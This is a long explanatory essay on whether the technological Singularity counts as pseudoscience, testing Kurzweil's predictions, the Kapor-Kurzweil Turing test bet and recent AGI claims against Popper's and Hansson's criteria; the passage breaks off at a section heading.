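# Is the Singularity a Pseudoscientific Claim?

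## What does the Singularity claim, and who calls it pseudoscience?

The technological Singularity is a predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence irreversibly transforms human life. Most of its forecasters expect it this century. Some think machines will have this intelligence, while others think people will gain it by merging with machines. They also disagree about the cause and the date. The best-known forecaster, the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, predicts 2045. Critics have called the idea pseudoscientific since at least 2008. People have used the word for several ideas, so judging the criticism requires knowing which one the critics mean.

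### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The term goes back to an obituary of John von Neumann, the mathematician behind the basic architecture of the modern computer, who died in 1957. In it, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about technical progress, which kept speeding up and seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as people know them. Ulam did not mention a superhuman mind. Von Neumann never wrote about the idea, as the science journalist Adam Becker points out in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), the second chapter of his book *More Everything Forever*.

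That part came from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes under Alan Turing during the war. In 1965 Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intellect far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine before the end of the twentieth century. In a 1962 essay he had given 1978 as a likely date and estimated the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

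In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) applied von Neumann's term to Good's argument. He saw four routes to superhuman intelligence: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that wakes up together with its users, an interface so intimate that its user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge also noted that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity.

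Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*, which defines the Singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He based the prediction on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolutionary and technological progress grows exponentially. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by a constant factor in each interval instead of increasing by a constant amount. In Becker's example, someone who saves a dollar a day has $11 on the eleventh day, while someone who starts with a dollar and doubles it daily has more than $1,000. Kurzweil thinks technology grows exponentially because people use each generation of tools to build the next one. His favourite example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two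 years.

Kurzweil concludes from this that an artificial intelligence will be able to do everything any human can do by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have merged with their machines and vastly multiplied their intelligence. The Romanian news outlet Mediafax reports that his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps both dates. The size of the promised gain in intelligence varies, however. Becker quotes Kurzweil promising a billionfold increase, while Mediafax, drawing on an interview in the *Guardian*, gives a millionfold one.

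### Three versions of the claim

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted these ideas into three schools, and his division is still the most useful one.

In the *accelerating-change version*, Kurzweil argues that technology as a whole improves exponentially, on a curve that leads to the Singularity by about 2045. Yudkowsky separates a modest core claim from a stronger one. The core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The stronger claim adds that this change follows smooth curves, which a forecaster can extend to predict a date. Kurzweil's date depends on the stronger claim, so a reader could accept the core claim and still think the date is unsupported.

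Good's version, the *intelligence explosion*, requires only a machine good enough at designing machines that each improvement makes the next one easier or quicker to find. It does not depend on extrapolating a trend in the history of technology.

The *horizon version*, which Yudkowsky calls the Event Horizon, is mainly Vinge's. In this version, once minds greater than ours are making the decisions, our models of the future stop working and we can't predict what comes next. Vinge described science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future". When people pressed him on what lay behind it, he liked to ask why they thought he had called it the Singularity. Kurzweil disagrees that the future is so opaque. He believes humans have enough power of abstraction to say meaningful things about life after 2045, and he has made many claims about it.

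Strong evidence against one version of the claim can be irrelevant to another. For thousands of years, the fastest a human being had travelled was roughly the speed of a horse, about 35 miles an hour. With steam trains, aircraft and rockets, the record climbed exponentially until 26 May 1969, when the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles an hour on their return from the Moon. Nobody had gone faster when Becker wrote more than fifty years later. Becker uses this record as evidence against the view that technology *as a whole* improves exponentially. It is not evidence against Good's argument, which needs advances in a single technology, the design of intelligent machines, to lead to further advances in that technology. And if Kurzweil's descriptions of the world after 2045 turned out to be nonsense, that would be consistent with Vinge's version, since he expected such descriptions to fail.

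The versions overlap. Kurzweil adopts Good's argument, since he also expects a machine of human-level intelligence to improve its own design in ever faster cycles. Doubts about the intelligence explosion therefore apply to part of Kurzweil's account too, but Good's argument does not depend on Kurzweil's historical curves.

In *The Singularity Controversy*, the computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016) concluded that every careful account predicting a Singularity by the middle of this century combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration means a rising rate of growth in some quantity, though writers differ on which one. Good chose intelligence, while Kurzweil chose computations per second per dollar. Discontinuity means a turning point in history, which Eden compares to the boundary around a black hole, past which an outside observer can see nothing. Superintelligence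 means minds so much more intelligent than ours that IQ scores would be meaningless.

Eden's three-part formula is stricter than Kurzweil's 2005 definition, and better, because it requires superintelligence. Under Kurzweil's wording, any technology that quickly and irreversibly changed how people live would count as a Singularity, and history already contains several of those. The formula also shows how someone can accept acceleration and superintelligence but reject the Singularity by denying that there will be a break in history. The physicist Eric Chaisson, one of Eden's examples, agrees that complexity in the universe has been building up at an accelerating pace and that superintelligence may be the next step, but he sees no reason to think this step more important than earlier ones.

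Eden also distinguishes superintelligent software from superintelligent enhanced humans. Writers tend to fear the software but are more hopeful about human enhancement. He complains that the press regularly confuses the two.

The meaning of the term is still disputed. On a podcast in July 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Two academics at the University of Sydney, Riemer and Peter (2026), replied in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that the term has a precise meaning, which they took from Vinge: machines surpass human intelligence and repeatedly improve themselves. They argued that today's systems do neither. The dispute is partly about what the machines can do and partly about which definition to use. Kurzweil defines the singularity as a period of very rapid change, which is a much easier condition to meet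 than Vinge's runaway self-improvement.

### The charge and the people who make it

The science journalist John Horgan debated Kurzweil as the invited sceptic at the 2008 Singularity Summit in San Jose. That year he wrote in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that scientists and engineers should be helping with the world's problems instead of indulging in "escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies like the Singularity". He later called the movement a cult in a Scientific American blog post, *Singularity Schtick*. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) quoted his 2008 sentence and said that he stood by it.

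At the summit, Horgan told the audience that medicine had made little headway against cancer and schizophrenia and that nobody knew how brains make minds. He said the same in 2025, though he admitted that ChatGPT had surprised him and that the new systems were already transforming the culture. If he is right about medicine, he has a decent argument against the accelerating-change version, but a stalled field of research shows at most that a general claim about progress is false. Horgan does not say what makes the Singularity *pseudoscientific* rather than wrong, and much of his complaint is moral. He objects that clever people are wasting effort and that rich ones are using a fantasy to win public money and influence.

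The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2011) went into more detail in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*. In the full title of his post, he asked whether Kurzweil was a visionary genius or a pseudoscientific crank, and he concluded "crank". Discussing the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he objected that Kurzweil uses "evolution" for quite different processes in biology and technology, that the charts of historical milestones are arbitrary, and that the idea of intelligence saturating the universe conflicts with the speed-of-light limit. He also criticized Kurzweil for writing a health book with a proponent of homeopathy.

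Pigliucci's final argument, which he thought might be decisive, was that if technological civilisations naturally bring on a Singularity that spreads through the cosmos, one of them should have done so long ago, yet we see no sign of it. This works only if other civilisations exist, so it is weaker than he supposed. Kurzweil had considered the same lack of evidence in 2005 and concluded instead that we are probably alone. His answer is consistent, but it supports one unverified claim with another, and Becker finds it rather convenient.

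In the comments under the post, several readers told Pigliucci that he had addressed only Kurzweil and not the intelligence explosion. One of them, who agreed with nearly everything else in the post, said he had beaten "the silliest person in the room". Pigliucci answered that Kurzweil was by far the most visible person in the room, and that he could not see how an intelligence explosion could happen without accelerating change. The first answer is reasonable if the target is a public movement. The second mistakes a result of an intelligence explosion for a premise of the argument. An intelligence explosion would be an acceleration once it began, but Good never assumed that technology in general had been accelerating beforehand.

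Eden wrote that critics dismissed the Singularity as speculative and empirically unsound, "if not pseudo-scientific". But by 2009 his group still could not tell which arguments the critics were attacking.

Other recent critics are just as hostile but make a different accusation. The philosopher Edmund Ugar (2025), in *On the "bullshit" of the intelligent explosion and singularity discourse*, regards such talk as futuristic hype that draws ethicists away from present harms such as algorithmic bias. Becker said in an interview, Hendrix's *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* (2025), that no science supports what technology leaders claim about AI. In his book, though, he says Kurzweil is not crazy, stupid or a lone crank, but "just mistaken." The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the intelligence explosion rests on assumptions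 about growth that its defenders have not adequately supported. Philosophers ordinarily criticise each other's hypotheses in this way, and Thorstad could be entirely right without anyone having done pseudoscience.

### What the word "pseudoscience" means

English speakers have used the word "pseudoscience" as an insult from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* traces it to 1796, when a historian applied it to alchemy, and compares proudly calling one's own work pseudoscience to boasting that it is bad science. Bárdos and Tuboly (2025), in *Science, Pseudoscience, and the Demarcation Problem*, quote the historian Michael Gordin making a similar point, that people only ever apply the label to somebody else's beliefs. If the word only expressed contempt, no one could be right or wrong in applying it to the Singularity.

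The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, gave it a definite content in 2013. On his definition a statement is pseudoscientific if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. It concerns a subject within the domain of science in the broad sense.
2. It is so severely unreliable that nobody can trust it.
3. It belongs to a doctrine whose leading proponents try to present it as the most reliable knowledge on its subject.

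The Singularity easily meets the condition about subject matter. Hansson defines science broadly as the practice that yields the most reliable statements available at the time about nature, human beings, their societies, their physical constructions and their thought. A forecast about computers and their effects on society is within that domain, so a futurist cannot answer the charge of pseudoscience by saying that futurism was never meant to be physics. The argument has to be about reliability and presentation, which also separate pseudoscience from several things that resemble it, including some in the Singularity's own history.

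In Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters wake in the far future to find that civilisation has vanished, probably because of a Singularity. As the philosopher Bradley Monton notes in *Pseudoscience*, writing a novel is neither scientific nor pseudoscientific. But Vinge added an afterword telling readers that there was objective evidence that a real Singularity was coming and that they would live through it. This is a claim about the real world, so readers can ask to see the evidence.

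Speculation presented as speculation is different from pseudoscience. Good's predicted date of 1978 was wrong, but he didn't present it as established knowledge. He published it in a collection he edited, subtitled *An Anthology of Partly-Baked Ideas*, in which he told readers that it is often better to be stimulating and wrong than boring and right. Horgan makes the same distinction. He doesn't object to the physicists Freeman Dyson and David Deutsch, who have published visions of the far future at least as grand as Kurzweil's, because they only invite readers to imagine.

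A false theory need not be pseudoscience either. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. Other laboratories failed to repeat the experiment, and within weeks, according to Bárdos and Tuboly, mainstream physicists had given up on the idea and the funding had stopped. Scientists found the mistake by ordinary scientific means. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that a person could still become a pseudoscientist by clinging to such a theory after its rejection.

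A young science is harder to distinguish from pseudoscience because it also has little evidence. Unlike pseudoscientists, though, its practitioners admit how little they have and try to get more. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to recent philosophical critics, comes close to doing this. It judges the most extreme scenarios highly improbable and defends only the more modest view that self-improving AI could bring changes that matter for safety within a short time. Kurzweil, by contrast, calls his generalisation a law and treats the Singularity as inevitable, so the condition about presentation fits him far better than it fits Good, who offered a partly-baked guess. Calling Kurzweil's claims overconfident does not settle whether they are also severely unreliable.

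Hansson framed his definition for statements, but its condition about presentation concerns a whole doctrine and how its leading proponents behave. A critic of the Singularity can therefore be judging a statement, a theory or the conduct of the people who defend it. "By 2029 a machine will be able to do everything a human being can do" is a statement, and it may come true for reasons unrelated to Kurzweil's. The law of accelerating returns and Good's account of machines that design better machines are theories, and Thorstad and Becker mostly criticise theories. Calling someone a "crank" is a judgement of how that person handles evidence and criticism, which is a matter of conduct.

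These judgments can differ. Good's statement about 1978 was wrong, but his theory never depended on the date, so the error did not refute it. Nor does how careful an advocate is determine whether the theory is sound. Horgan's 2008 phrase covers predictions, theories and advocates all at once, which makes it memorable and rather hard to test.

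## Can a prediction of the Singularity be proved wrong?

People who call a claim pseudoscientific often mean that nothing could ever show it to be wrong. In *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2010, the science journalist John Rennie wrote that most of Kurzweil's predictions come with so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". This idea comes from Karl Popper, who proposed in 1934 that a theory belongs to empirical science only if experience could refute it. Popper first wanted to separate science from metaphysics and only later spoke of pseudoscience. His proposal is still the best-known *demarcation criterion*, a test for telling science from non-science.

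### What Popper's criterion requires

Popper started from a difference between proof and refutation. Counting white swans can never prove that all swans are white, because the next one might be black, but a single black swan would refute the claim. A statement is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would contradict it, even if nobody ever makes that observation. A true statement can therefore be falsifiable.

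Einstein's theory of relativity was Popper's model of a testable theory, as Bárdos and Tuboly explain. It predicted how far the Sun's gravity would bend starlight, and the astronomers who measured the bending during the 1919 eclipse could have found a different figure. Popper thought that Freud's psychoanalysis could not be tested in this way, because its followers could explain any behaviour by some unconscious motive.

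Unlike the sentence about swans, "Machines will some day surpass human intelligence" can be proved but not refuted. Logicians call it a purely existential statement because it claims only that there is at least one future date on which machines surpass us. If they do so next year, that will prove the statement true. If they have not done so in a thousand years, they might still do so the year after. To refute the statement, someone would have to check every future date, which is impossible.

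A claim of this form need not be pseudoscientific. "There is life on some other planet" has the same form, and astronomers who look for such life are not pseudoscientists. They make the claim testable by narrowing it to a particular planet and chemical trace. A forecaster can narrow a claim by adding a date. If the claim is "Machines will surpass human intelligence by 2045", people can check it on 1 January 2046, provided they agree on what "surpass" means. Events could prove the forecast right at any time before then, but a critic has to wait for the deadline to show that it was wrong.

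Adding a date to a prediction is easy, however. "Aliens will land in Paris before 2031" is as falsifiable as the prediction of an eclipse. Popper's criterion concerns a statement's risk of being proved wrong, and that risk can be high even when no one has a good reason to believe the statement.

No single outcome can contradict a forecast stated as a probability, unless the probability was 0% or 100%. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put one of Kurzweil's predictions to the users of Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts. In October 2025 the pooled forecast was 85%, based on 525 forecasters. If no AI completes the test before 2030, they can reply that they had allowed a 15% chance of that. Vinge's prediction is similarly hard to prove wrong, because he said only that he would be surprised by a Singularity after 2030.

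A run of such forecasts is easier to test than a single one. Suppose someone gives each of twenty unrelated events an 85% chance, and only ten of them happen. If the probabilities were right, a result that bad would occur about once in 4,000 tries. It still doesn't strictly contradict the forecasts, and Popper accepted that scientists must decide how improbable a result must be to count as a refutation. But the Singularity would happen only once, so readers who want to test a probability for it can only score the same forecaster's predictions of other events.

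### Five statements by Kurzweil

Kurzweil's statements differ greatly in how easily they could be proved wrong. Three of the five below come from his half of *Bet 1*, in which Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) gave their reasons for opposite forecasts about machine intelligence. IEEE Spectrum quotes the other two, one from a 2005 talk and one from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

| Statement | Kind | What would refute it |
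|---|---|---|
| Conventional silicon circuits will match the processing capacity of the human brain before 2020 | Dated and measurable | No silicon computer reaching his figure by the end of 2019 |
| Within 20 to 25 years of 2002, people will be able to send scanners the size of blood cells through the brain's capillaries | Dated and measurable | No such scanner by the end of 2027 |
| "By 2010 computers will disappear" | Dated but vague | Taken literally, one visible computer in 2010 |
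| In 2009, personal computers come in many sizes and shapes and are commonly embedded in clothing and jewellery | Conjunctive | The failure of either half |
| A computer that reaches human-level intelligence "will necessarily soar past it" | Undated | Nothing, since it could always happen later |

The statement about silicon circuits is testable because Kurzweil showed his arithmetic. He multiplied a hundred billion neurons by a thousand connections each and by 200 signals a second, which gives 20 million billion operations a second. The Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2 passed that rate in 2013. That does not settle whether the figure is a fair estimate of what a brain does, and Kurzweil said that the software of intelligence would be the harder part.

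He called the scanners a "conservative expectation" but added that researchers could work out the brain's methods without them. If 2027 ends with no such scanner, he will have been wrong about the scanners, but that failure will not refute his account of how machines become intelligent. This is not improper, because he said beforehand which part of his case did not depend on the scanners.

The prediction that "computers will disappear" is harder to interpret. It is false if taken literally, but Kurzweil did not mean it that way. If he meant that small devices would take over much of what desktop computers did, the prediction was hardly a forecast. As Rennie pointed out, it was already true when Kurzweil made it, since many people in his audience probably had a smartphone or an electronic organiser in their pockets.

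A conjunctive statement, one that joins several claims with "and", is false if any one of them is false, so it is riskier than each claim alone. Three independent claims that each have an 80% chance of coming true have only a 51% chance of all coming true. But readers rarely judge such statements this way and tend to give credit for the parts that came true.

Some vague predictions could be made testable. *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006) forecast that within about twenty years, or by about now, people would have reverse-engineered the principles of operation of the several hundred information-processing regions of the human brain. "Principles of operation" is loose, but in 2002 Kurzweil had counted two dozen regions as already done because computer models of them matched the performance of the originals. A critic could therefore ask for a list of the remaining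 regions, with a working model for each. If most of them have no such model, the forecast has failed by Kurzweil's own earlier standard.

### What could anyone measure in 2046?

Kurzweil's central prediction, that intelligence will grow a millionfold by 2045 (or a billionfold in another version), is harder to make testable because it's not clear what the number measures.

An IQ score can't show that something is "a million times" more intelligent, because it records how a person ranks against other people, on a scale that sets the average at 100. Someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Such multiples make sense only on a scale with a true zero, such as length, speed or money.

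Computing power has such a scale, and Kurzweil's date depends on it. In 2006 he estimated that 10 quadrillion calculations a second would be enough to recreate a human brain, and he expected computers billions of times more powerful than that by the 2040s. Engineers in 2046 could check this hardware forecast, but that would not test his conclusion about intelligence. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reports that he dates the Singularity to the time when the hardware being produced is a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. The page objects that nothing in particular has to happen at that level, and that the events he predicts for the early 2030s would already seem disruptive enough. It also finds a gap in the calculation, because he draws a conclusion about the total stock of hardware from the rate at which people produce it.

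Speed on a fixed task would be a better measure. A machine a million times faster than a person would do in one second what takes the person about eleven and a half days of continuous work. If researchers chose a list of tasks now, they could time people with and without their machines in 2046 and see whether the ratio was close to a million. The test would still not measure anything a superior mind could do that people cannot do at all.

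No measurement could refute the millionfold claim as it stands, because nobody has said what to measure. The broader prediction of a transformation is easier to refute. If people in 2046 think with the same unaided brains and live much as they do today, Kurzweil was wrong on any reading. But there are many possible futures between that one and the full Singularity, and in those he and his critics could disagree about whether the prediction had come true.

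Kurzweil has made the disagreement more likely by conceding that the Singularity is "not a discrete event". The writer Kevin Kelly had objected that an exponential curve is smooth and looks the same everywhere, so no point on it is special. Kurzweil agreed, but said that smooth growth can still be explosive. Only a few thousand scientists cared when a computer network doubled from 10,000 connected machines to 20,000, but its doubling from 10 million to 20 million changed society. That is a fair answer to Kelly, but it means that 2045 marks a stretch of a curve, so nobody will be able to name the day on which the Singularity did or did not arrive.

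### A bet with written rules

In 2002 Kurzweil agreed to much stricter terms when he and the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor bet $20,000 over whether a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, with the money going to a charity of the winner's choice. It was the first wager on Long Bets, a project that, as Wired explained at the time, keeps the terms of a bet public until it is settled.

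Turing proposed his test in 1950 as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Turing left most of the details open, and people have filled them in differently. Many writers mention five minutes of conversation and a 70% rate of correct answers, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that he gave those figures in a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000. The same paper describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. Players correctly identified their partner in 68% of all games and in 60% of the games against bots, so anyone who took 70% as the pass mark could say the machines had passed.

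The rules of the bet, which Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out, leave much less to argue about:

1. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil or his nominee has one seat, Kapor or his nominee has another, and those two choose somebody with a middle position for the third.
2. The committee appoints three human judges and three human *foils*, people who compete with the computer to seem human. The judges must not know the foils.
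3. Each judge interviews the computer and each foil for two hours by text message. That makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all. Anyone may invent a life story.
4. Each judge then says whether each of the four is human or machine, and ranks them from least to most human.
5. The computer passes if it convinces at least two of the three judges that it is human, and if its median rank equals or exceeds that of at least two of the three foils.

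The judges and foils may not use machine intelligence, so a judge cannot run the transcript through another AI. The committee can hold trial sessions before 2029, and Kurzweil wins as soon as a computer passes one.

The rules have at least one gap: each session must include three or more trials, but the rules don't specify how many of these the computer must pass. Even a machine that nobody could tell from a person would sometimes rank below two of the three foils by chance, so the committee would have to fix the number beforehand. The two men can also change the general rules, but only if the rules prove inconsistent, unfair, unworkable or contrary to Turing's intent. "Unfair" can be interpreted broadly, but while both men are available, neither can change anything without the other's consent.

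Long Bets records the wager in Kapor's words: "By 2029 no computer - or 'machine intelligence' - will have passed the Turing Test." By Popper's standard this is an excellent statement, since a single pass would refute it. Kurzweil predicts the opposite, so nothing can refute his prediction until 2029 ends without a pass.

The result will be a weaker test of the theories behind the two forecasts. Kurzweil expected to win because researchers would scan the brain, learn how each region works and copy its methods in a computer. Today's large language models learned from vast amounts of text instead. If one of them passes, Kurzweil will win the bet in a way he did not predict. A pass would also cast doubt on Kapor's theory. He argued that most of what people know comes from having a body and feelings, and that much of it is never written down, so a smart judge would detect a machine that had learned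 from books.

### Have machines already passed?

Jones and Bergen (2026), who first released their results in 2025, give some evidence against Kapor's argument in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website for hiring research participants. Each interrogator typed to a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and had up to five minutes to decide which was the person. Interrogators who were only guessing would pick the machine as the person half the time.

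Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games, much more often than they chose the actual human. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56%. Jones and Bergen had told both models to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When they gave the models some background information and told them only to convince the interrogator that they were human, the rates fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa. Interrogators chose ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot included to check that they were paying attention, in 23% of its games.

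Because five minutes is short, they ran another 396 games of fifteen minutes each. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5, won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

This does not settle the bet. Kapor's judges would have two hours with each candidate, eight times as long as the longer games, and would compare the computer with three people instead of one. A committee that includes both bettors would choose the judges. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that tests of an hour or more might be more exacting, and that nobody knows whether experts in AI or psychology would judge better than the public.

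Even so, the interrogators who asked about human experiences were among the least successful at spotting the machine. Jones and Bergen suggest that the models had read a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, which is the knowledge Kapor thought a machine could not get from books. The results also weaken Kurzweil's argument. He wrote that a machine without fully human intelligence could not use tricks to pass a properly designed test, but only 12% of the games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, and a change of instructions determined whether a model passed. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test may measure how human a machine seems rather than how intelligent it is. Kurzweil can answer that a five-minute test is not properly designed.

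A later experiment came closer to the length the bet requires. In May 2026 Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran the test in Finnish, expecting the machine to fail because it had been trained on far less Finnish than English. In 36 games of 30 to 100 minutes, the judges identified ChatGPT 5.2 correctly 17 times, got it wrong 16 times and could not decide three times. Many judges erred by taking colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer.

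These games were long, but the judges asked only about five questions each on average and had to answer someone else's questions during the same session. The small sample also made it easier to pass, because the researchers counted a result as a pass if it did not differ significantly from chance. With undecided cases excluded, the results are compatible with judges being right about two-thirds of the time. The paper also mentions other experiments with different results, including one in which a model could use rock climbers' slang but could not talk convincingly about fear, so Kapor's argument still holds on that subject at least.

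### Has AGI arrived?

The argument about the Turing test at least concerns published rules. In September 2026 a dispute broke out over whether *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly a machine with the whole range of human intellectual ability, had just arrived, as predicted. Nobody had agreed on rules for judging that prediction.

OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" at the press briefing. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in remarks that Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) quotes from the technology site The New Stack. Days earlier, his colleague Sam Altman had reportedly called it "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived but did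 not define it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that declaring victory without a definition only muddied the debate, and that Astra fell short of the usual definitions anyway, as Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports Astra's results alongside this definition, including 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on a test of automating work that takes several steps. These scores can't settle whether Astra meets the definition, because the charter doesn't say whether "most" work means most jobs, most tasks or most wages, or whether it includes manual work. OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials that it had achieved AGI.

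Even a numerical test needs its conditions fixed in advance. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, Astra scored 99.9% when the software around it let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% under the standard conditions, which did not. A forecaster who had predicted "90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026" would have been right or wrong depending on a detail few people would have thought to specify. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the organisation behind the test says neither score proves AGI, because its puzzles are closed and predictable, unlike the real world.

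Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 sets a far higher standard than OpenAI's charter. Read literally, it requires a machine to be able to do everything that any human can do, so a single task that some person can do and no machine can would refute it. That makes it one of his most falsifiable claims. Its defenders will be tempted to soften it when the date comes, perhaps by saying that he meant only mental work.

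### Refuted or irrefutable?

Critics say that nobody can refute Kurzweil's predictions, and also that many of them have failed. These claims cannot both be true of the same prediction, which is a problem for Rennie's complaint.

The same problem arose in earlier debates about creationism and astrology. After a 1981 trial over teaching creationism in Arkansas schools, the judge ruled that "creation science" was not science, partly because it was unfalsifiable. Yet many creationists believe that the world is about 6,000 years old, a claim that can be tested and is false. Similarly, Popper had dismissed astrology as too vague to refute, but the historian of science Thomas Kuhn replied that astrologers had made many predictions "that categorically failed".

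Popper's account of Marxism describes how a theory can be refuted and then made irrefutable by its defenders. As Bárdos and Tuboly describe it, he thought Marx had made a testable prediction, that revolution would come where capitalism was most developed. When it came in Russia instead, the theory was scientific but false. Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence until the two agreed, and in Popper's view this revised version was irrefutable.

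A change of this kind is an *immunising move*, a change of meaning, date or standard that saves a claim from the evidence against it. The philosopher Maarten Boudry doubts that any general definition of unreliability could cover every pseudoscience, so he thinks critics should study such moves, and other strategies that defenders use to make a doctrine appear legitimate. He calls these strategies deceptive, but a person can make an immunising move sincerely.

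Some changes to a theory are legitimate. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling it off course. They calculated where to look, and in 1846 observers found Neptune there. That change exposed the theory to a new test, whereas an immunising move removes an existing test without adding one.

IEEE Spectrum reports several defences by Kurzweil that did not expose him to a new test. He had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common by 2009. When a blogger questioned this, he answered that they were already in common use, though a 2008 market survey had forecast that even by 2015 they would make up only a quarter of the memory market and 6% of the rest. He had also predicted glasses with displays that project images into the wearer's eyes. He defended this prediction by saying that some such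 systems existed and that he had never said they would be common. He read "common" very generously when defending his prediction about chips, but relied on the exact wording of his prediction about glasses.

Rennie is therefore right about these defences, but "unfalsifiable" is the wrong word for the predictions themselves. If "common" has its ordinary meaning, the prediction about chips could be tested, and it turned out to be false. Only some of Kurzweil's statements, such as the undated one about machines soaring past us, were impossible to refute from the start.

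He has behaved differently over the bet. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil could have claimed his winnings, but he tried the program himself, found it lacking and published the transcript, and he expected a long period of dubious claims that computers had passed, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). In a 2022 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, he said he did not think fifteen minutes was long enough for a Turing test. Both times he held out for a standard that made his own prediction harder to fulfil. He had agreed the bet's rules with an opponent before anyone knew the result, whereas he decided what the predictions in his books had meant after their dates had passed.

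## Is the law of accelerating returns a scientific law?

Kurzweil's dates come from his law of accelerating returns, which could be sound even if he has been careless about what his predictions meant. A scientific law holds wherever its conditions are met, so people can apply it to cases they have not yet seen, whereas a trend describes what happened over some period and may stop. Kurzweil needs something close to a law to infer a Singularity in 2045 from past progress.

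### Kurzweil's reasoning

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) starts from a feedback loop in which each generation of tools helps build the next. If the rate of progress is proportional to the progress already made, growth is exponential. He then adds a second feedback loop, in which people invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself grows exponentially. He calls this double exponential growth. He also regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution and applies the same law to both.

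Exponential growth usually runs into a limit. Rabbits in a new habitat multiply until they run short of food and space. Kurzweil raised this objection himself and answered that it applies to each method but not to the process as a whole. Each method follows an *S-curve*, improving slowly, then quickly, then leveling off. Another method then takes over and follows its own S-curve. Computing has had five such methods, from the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth. In 2001 Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019, with three-dimensional circuits as the likely successor.

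Kurzweil offers two kinds of evidence for the law. First, he plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought in 49 machines from across the twentieth century, and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Second, he charted milestones from the origin of life to the computer, and the gaps between them get shorter over time.

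Kurzweil also estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. The arithmetic is roughly right, since a rate that doubles every ten years gives about 14,800 years' worth in a century, and more if the doubling time also shrinks. But nobody has defined a year of progress as a unit that can be measured, the way engineers can measure how much computing a dollar buys.

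The scope of the law has also varied. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that it applied "to all of technology, indeed to any true evolutionary process". In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he makes the narrower claim that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. The human speed record went unbroken for decades after Apollo 10, which counts against only the broader claim.

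### Very fast growth and infinite growth

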